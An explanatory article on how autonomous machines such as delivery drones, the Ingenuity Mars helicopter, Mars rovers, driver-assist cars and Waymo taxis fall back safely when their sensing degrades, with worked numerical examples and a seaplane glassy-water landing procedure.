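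Under the reported two-of-three rule, a false reading from the laser would not by itself have stopped the propellers, because both squat switches would have indicated that the drone was still flying. Unlike the laser, a squat switch relies on physical contact, so rain or dust in the air does not affect it. However, the two switches are identical, and packed mud or ice could jam both.

Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 is safer than the MK27. The company is right that the presence of a switch proves little unless we know how the software uses it. An NTSB report on a different, remotely controlled prototype describes software that set the lift motors to idle if either the squat switches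 closed or the accelerometers registered a spike. Under such a rule, each added sensor creates another way for the motors to be stopped by mistake.

The right rule depends on which mistake is worse. A drone that falsely detects a landing in mid-air shuts off its motors and falls, whereas one that misses a real landing keeps its propellers spinning on the ground. The second mistake can injure somebody nearby, but it is usually less serious at a closed test range, which favours requiring agreement before a shutdown.

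A comparison with the drone's estimated motion might also have prevented the crashes. A drone cannot drop 66 metres instantly, so an innovation gate could have rejected a sudden reading of zero. The gate would not have helped if the altitude had drifted slowly towards zero, and the public accounts do not explain how the error developed.

In early 2025, while its drones were out of service, Amazon wrote that dust near Phoenix could in "extremely rare cases" cause inaccurate altitude data. The Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on 12 March, and commercial flights resumed in April. Amazon said the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so that one bad laser reading cannot cause an accident. The company declined to explain how the system works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other inputs also need clear air.

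## Fallback: what to do once sensing is degraded

A second kind of sensor makes a machine less likely to lose track of its motion, but thick dust or dense fog can still defeat every sensor on board. Designers therefore plan a fallback, which is what the machine does once it detects that its normal sensing is unreliable. The simplest fallback is to stop. That works well for a rover on Mars, but a helicopter cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops on a freeway blocks the traffic behind it.

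### Fail-safe, fail-operational and minimal risk condition

A fail-safe system moves to a harmless state after a failure. Railway engineers, for example, build signals so that a loss of power stops the trains. A fail-operational system continues its task after a failure, perhaps more slowly or less accurately. An automatic landing system may have to be fail-operational just before touchdown in fog, when the crew would have no time to take over.

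In driving automation, a minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state to which a driver or an automated system brings a vehicle that cannot or should not finish its trip. The risk is minimal only compared with the vehicle's other options and may still be high. A car on a wide shoulder is much safer than one stopped in the middle lane, but pulling over requires a view of the traffic and several seconds of steering and braking. The car has to be fail-operational for those seconds to reach a safe state.

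### The information a fallback needs

A fallback must work without the information the machine has lost. To check this, a designer can list what each step requires and cross out whatever came from the failed sensing. If the machine cannot carry out a step with what is left, the fallback will fail in the conditions that trigger it.

| Machine and loss | Fallback | What the fallback needs | Does it pass? |
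|---|---|---|---|
| Rover that cannot track features | Stop and wait for instructions | Brakes | Yes |
| Mars helicopter that cannot track features | Land at once | Horizontal speed | Only for a few seconds |
| Camera-only car in fog | Pull onto the shoulder | A view of the lane edge and the traffic | No |
| Camera-only car in fog | Stop in the lane | Brakes, and drivers behind who can see the car | In part |
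| Seaplane over mirror-smooth water | Descend slowly at a fixed rate | Flight instruments and a long stretch of water | Yes |

The helicopter's fallback works for a few seconds after a sensor is lost because the software still has the last good speed estimate and can update it using inertial sensors. If the error in that estimate grows at a rate r and the fallback tolerates an error of at most L, the machine has L/r seconds to finish the fallback, minus the time it took to detect the problem.

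### Ingenuity's "land now" response

From its first flight, Ingenuity carried a program called LAND_NOW that would land it as soon as possible if any of "a few dozen off-nominal scenarios" occurred, according to JPL's *NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023). In NASA's *The Long Wait*, chief engineer Travis Brown explains that the team considered many responses during development, but that landing immediately is almost always the best one for a machine as unstable and time-sensitive as a helicopter.

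The program first ran on Mars during Flight 53, on 22 July 2023. The helicopter was flying at 5 metres, on a leg planned at 2.5 m/s, when it lost more camera images than the software could tolerate. It landed safely after 74 of a planned 136 seconds. Digital Trends reports that on Flight 71 Ingenuity reached 12 metres and 7 m/s, then came down after 35 seconds, having covered 71 metres of a 358-metre route. It landed at five times the design limit for horizontal speed.

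Height may explain part of the difference. With the constant one-degree tilt error from the earlier example, horizontal speed reaches the landing limit after 7.7 seconds. At a descent rate of 1 m/s, the helicopter could therefore land within the limit from any height up to 7.7 metres. On these assumptions, the fallback suited the 5-metre height NASA originally designed for, but not the later flights at 12 metres. The actual tilt errors are not public, so the true cut-off could be higher or lower.

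Flight 71 also had more speed to lose. If the helicopter brakes from 7 m/s without a camera and removes only 95 percent of its speed, it is still moving at 0.35 m/s.

For short periods, inertial navigation alone can work better than navigation that uses a faulty camera. The wrong timestamps on Flight 6 made Ingenuity roll and pitch by more than 20 degrees. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, the oscillation ended in the final moments of the descent, when the software stopped using the camera, as it did on every landing. The helicopter then touched down at its design speed.

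JPL does not say whether LAND_NOW ran on Flight 72. It would probably have made little difference, because the helicopter had begun its planned descent about a second before the features ran out.

Hovering in place and flying back to rockier ground would not work, because both require an estimate of horizontal speed. Climbing requires only the altimeter and might bring larger features into view, but if it does not, the descent that follows takes longer. Descending faster looks more promising. At 2 m/s, a descent from 12 metres takes 6 seconds, in which the one-degree error adds about 0.4 m/s of horizontal speed, and the software could use the working altimeter to determine when to slow down for touchdown. But a helicopter that sinks too quickly into its own downwash can lose lift, which limits how fast it can descend.

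A new feature can also make an existing fallback unsafe. The 2022 software update that let Ingenuity divert to landing spots free of rocks also allowed it to divert during emergency landings. A month before Flight 53, the team discovered that these emergency diversions could destroy the helicopter and disabled them. NASA does not explain how this could happen. One weakness is that a diversion relies on the camera, and a camera problem may have caused the emergency.

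### Rovers that can wait

NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004, estimated their position from wheel rotation and an inertial unit. When their wheels slipped on slopes and sand, they could correct the estimate with visual odometry from a pair of cameras. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies report in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that the software found a solution in 590 of 609 attempts on Spirit (97 percent) and 828 of 875 on Opportunity (95 percent). Most failures came from a lack of features or from moves too large for the images to overlap enough, such as a 40-degree turn.

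When visual odometry failed, the rover normally kept driving, using the position estimate from its wheels and inertial unit. This often worked on Opportunity's route, because the smoothest ground also tended to be flat, where the wheels gave a good enough position. Piles of sand also lacked features, but they made the wheels slip. On its 446th Martian day, Opportunity drove into a sand ripple, later named Purgatory, without using visual odometry. Its wheels turned far enough to travel 50 metres, but the churned-up tracks were only 2 metres long.

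To free Opportunity, its drivers commanded 2 metres of driving at a time. They programmed the rover to stop as soon as visual odometry measured real movement or failed to find a solution. The sand had too few features, so they aimed the cameras at the rover's tracks. During the first eight days of driving, Opportunity moved no more than 7 centimetres a day. Maimone and colleagues compared the onboard estimates with others calculated from sharper images, and the average difference per step was about 2 millimetres or less. On day 484, the drive stopped after visual odometry failed three times. These failures were a good sign, because they occurred when the rover had moved too far for the software to find the same features again.

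From then on, Opportunity checked regularly for slip when crossing sand. After at most 5 metres of driving without visual odometry, it used visual odometry to measure a 20-centimetre move, and stopped if it had covered less than a set fraction of that distance. Such a stop took one day, whereas getting out of Purgatory had taken 39. On those figures, stopping saves time on average if driving on has more than a 1 in 39 chance (about 2.6 percent) of leading to another Purgatory. Continuous visual odometry would have caught slipping sooner, but each step took nearly three minutes to compute, which limited the rover to about 10 metres an hour.

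Stopping requires no position estimate, and a parked rover can usually wait for instructions from Earth. But the software must first detect that something is wrong. The 2019 paper on planning camera directions attributes a failure on day 235 to a lack of useful features. Maimone and colleagues describe a silent failure. Opportunity's cameras faced two small rocks and the rover's own shadow, and most of the usable features lay on the shadow. The software treated the shadow's motion as the ground's and produced a wrong estimate, much as in the earlier thought experiment about Ingenuity. A rule that stops the rover when the software finds no solution would not have helped, because it did find one. The rates of 97 and 95 percent likewise measure how often the software found a solution, not how often the solution was correct.

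The drivers responded by accounting for the shadow when they planned drives. A later version of the software also let them set limits on the size and direction of each correction, based on the terrain they expected.

### Cars that stop in traffic

If fog blinds a car's cameras and the car brakes to a halt in its lane, the driver behind may see it too late to stop. Slowing down with the hazard lights on gives that driver more time, so it is often a better first step than stopping, provided the car can still follow its lane.

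Two Tesla drivers died after other vehicles struck their stationary cars on US freeways in October 2025. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes a crash in Florida at about 9:25 pm on 6 October. A truck clipped a Model 3 standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 and pushed it into a second truck. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that a pickup hit a stopped Model 3 from behind in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am on 31 October.

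Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla filed with NHTSA. In both, Tesla listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero. It redacted the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. In the Florida case, the public version does not show whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system.

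No public evidence establishes that degraded sensing made either car stop. Both crashes happened in the dark, when cameras work less well but drivers are also more likely to be drowsy. Electrek suggests that in the Florida crash the system may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, known as phantom braking, or the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system was still controlling the car. Whatever the cause, the crashes show how dangerous a stationary car on a freeway can be.

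With driver assistance, the human driver is the fallback. This works if the driver can see what the cameras cannot, for instance when dirt covers a lens. Thick fog obscures the driver's view as well as the cameras', so taking over may not restore the lost information. It can still help if the driver slows down early, which doesn't require seeing the obstacle ahead.

### Landing without the missing cue

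Seaplane pilots have a fallback for landing on calm, glassy water, the kind of surface that made honeybees crash. In a normal landing, the pilot judges the height above the water and raises the nose just before touchdown, a manoeuvre called a flare. Over glassy water, pilots can't judge height reliably. They may flare too high, stall and drop nose first, or flare too late and fly into the water at speed. In its seaplane handbook, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommends a landing that does not depend on knowing the exact height.

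1. Make a normal approach, but prepare to land at an altitude well above the surface. With few visual cues and no current altimeter setting, this might be 200 feet (61 metres).
2. At that altitude, raise the nose to the angle normally used for touchdown.
3. Set the power for a descent of no more than 150 feet per minute (0.76 m/s), at about 10 knots above stall speed.
4. Hold the angle, airspeed and descent rate until the floats touch the water, without a flare.
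5. Close the throttle only when the seaplane is firmly on the water.

The pilot can read the airspeed and descent rate from instruments that need no view of the water. Height still affects where the seaplane touches down, but no longer how hard. The last step guards against mistaking the first contact with the water for a completed landing. The FAA describes accidents in which pilots cut the power after the first contact, when the seaplane had skipped 10 to 15 feet back into the air.

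The procedure needs a long stretch of water. A descent from 200 feet takes 80 seconds, in which a seaplane flying at 60 knots covers about 2.5 kilometres. With an accurate altimeter, the pilot could begin at 50 feet, for example, and need only about 600 metres. On a small lake, it may be better to follow the FAA's simpler suggestion of landing near the shore and using it to judge height. The fallback also has to begin while normal sensing still works. According to Midwest Flyer, the pilot must set the nose angle, airspeed and descent rate before losing sight of outside references such as the shoreline, and otherwise must go around.

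This procedure lets a seaplane pilot land without an accurate height because the pilot knows the aircraft's speed well enough and the floats can slide forward over water. Ingenuity could not have used it because the helicopter could measure its height but not its horizontal speed, and its legs could tolerate very little horizontal motion at touchdown.

Helicopter pilots face a similar problem when the rotor blows up dust that hides the ground. Landings accounted for about 80 percent of the US Army's damaging dust incidents between 2001 and 2007. Pilots can reduce their time in the cloud by flying the approach straight to the ground without hovering. Where the surface allows, they can touch down with some forward speed so that the densest dust stays behind the cockpit. If they lose sight of the ground too early, they climb away. Ground crews can also prepare the site to keep the dust down.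 Some displays show the pilot an image of the landing area recorded before the dust rose. This works as long as nothing there has moved and the helicopter can still determine its position.

### Choosing a route with enough features

Planners can sometimes avoid needing a fallback by keeping the machine away from ground where its sensing will fail. Cruise missiles that navigate by terrain matching measure the height profile of the ground with an altimeter and compare it with a stored map. Flat desert has almost no profile to match, so mission planners have to send the missiles over hills or ridges where they can fix their position.

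Height readings fix a missile's position less accurately over flatter ground. Suppose a missile takes 64 readings, each with a combined altimeter and map error of 3 metres, over ground that typically slopes by 5 percent. If the computer finds the right part of the map, the position along the track is accurate to about 3/(0.05 × √64), or 7.5 metres. Over desert with a typical slope of 0.1 percent, the error is about 375 metres.

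Perception-aware planning chooses a route partly by how well the vehicle will be able to sense along it. Suppose a helicopter on Mars can fly 300 metres straight to its target at 3 m/s, including 60 metres over bare sand, or take a 360-metre detour with only 9 metres of sand. On the direct route it would have no useful images for 20 seconds, during which a one-degree tilt error would add 1.3 m/s of undetected speed. The detour reduces this to 3 seconds and 0.2 m/s, but takes 20 seconds longer. If the planner adds a time penalty for each second over sand, it picks the detour once that penalty exceeds about 1.2 seconds. A fixed limit on time over sand would be safer, because with a penalty alone the planner can still accept too long a gap if the route is short enough.

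In the earlier experiment with a drone in a mostly black room, the planner favoured views of textured surfaces. A vehicle can also improve its view without changing its route. Opportunity's drivers often drove it backwards over sand to give the cameras a clear view of its tracks. Maimone and colleagues recommended that future rovers search for textured ground on their own.

A planner can avoid bare ground only if it has data showing where that ground is. The best orbital images that Maimone and colleagues mention have a resolution of about 25 centimetres per pixel, which is far too coarse to show the 3-centimetre pebbles that a low-flying helicopter might track.

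Avoiding one hazard can also lead a machine towards another. Ingenuity's altimeter was sensitive to large changes in the terrain, so the team generally planned routes over the smoothest and flattest ground available, according to NASA. Such ground also gives the helicopter safe places to land, but it may have fewer rocks for the camera to track. A planner that scores routes on flatness but not texture could therefore steer the helicopter towards sand that the camera cannot use.

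### When a whole fleet is cautious

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco tested Waymo's fallback on hundreds of streets at once. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo taxis were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

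During the outage, the cars' cameras still worked, but the traffic signals they depend on were dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

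It is sensible for a single car to send the company a request, because a short wait does little harm compared with a collision in an unfamiliar situation. But the wait grows sharply when many cars send requests at once. As a simplified example, suppose 800 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes when they are moving, and the company can answer 40 requests a minute.

- If one crossing in five leads to a request, the fleet makes 32 requests a minute. The staff can keep up, and the cars wait only briefly.
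- If one crossing in three leads to a request, the fleet starts by making 53 a minute and a queue forms. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue levels off at about 200 cars, when the other 600 make exactly 40 requests a minute. Each car then waits about five minutes.

A modest increase in caution leaves a quarter of the fleet standing at intersections, where the cars block buses and fire engines. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the real queue may have been much smaller. The problem resembles a common-cause failure, because one event that affects all the cars can overwhelm a company that plans its staffing as though they run into trouble independently.

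Waymo eventually paused the service as city officials urged people to stay off the streets. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. The kerb is a much better place to stop than an intersection, but a car needs to get there before the surrounding streets jam.

Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". In the example, the queue would disappear if a slightly smaller share of crossings led to a confirmation request. The change also removes some checks that might have caught a mistake, and Waymo's account includes no figures on how often confirmation changed what a car did. If the cars receive outage information and confirmations over a mobile network, the new fallback also depends on that network, which can fail in a long power cut when the masts' batteries run out.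 The cars therefore still need a way to cross a dark intersection, or to pull over before reaching it, without a message from the company.
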